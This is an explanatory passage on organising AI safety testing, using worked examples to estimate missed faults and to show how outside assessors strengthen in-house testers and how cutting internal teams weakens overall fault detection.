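Independent testing can also help to estimate how many faults the in-house team misses. In an invented example, the in-house team finds 40 faults in a model. Outsiders who haven't seen its list find 20, and 10 of these are on both lists. The in-house team therefore found half of the outsiders' faults. If it also found half of all the faults, the total is about:

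40 × 20 / 10 = 80

The two teams found 50 different faults, which leaves an estimated 30 still to be found. The method assumes that the faults one team finds are no easier than average for the other team to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also fails if the outsiders read the in-house list first, so they should do some of their testing before they see it.

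Outside checks can give in-house testers more influence. A manager who has dismissed a tester's warning will find it harder to dismiss the same warning from an outside assessor such as Apollo, especially if the board's committee has read it too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reported outsiders' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". An assessor puts more pressure on a manager if it can publish separately or go straight to the board than if the company decides which findings to report.

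But executives may also see outside assessors as a reason to employ fewer testers of their own. Suppose that an in-house team catches 70 per cent of serious faults, and outsiders catch half of those it misses. Together they catch:

1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

If the company then cuts the in-house team until it catches only 45 per cent, the combined figure becomes:

1 − 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73

This is hardly better than the original team did alone, and when the outsiders leave, the company will catch only 45 per cent. It may not notice the loss, because the outsiders' reports will contain more findings than before and the arrangement will seem to be working.

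An organisation that relies on outside experts can lose them quickly. The Pentagon's test office lost its contractors in 2025 and, for a time, much of its access to test data. An AI developer can protect itself by keeping the outside assessors' tests and records, and by not counting those assessors when it decides how many evaluators it needs. It will also need its own staff to act on what the assessors find. After the summer trial, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the two researchers had not checked the fixes.
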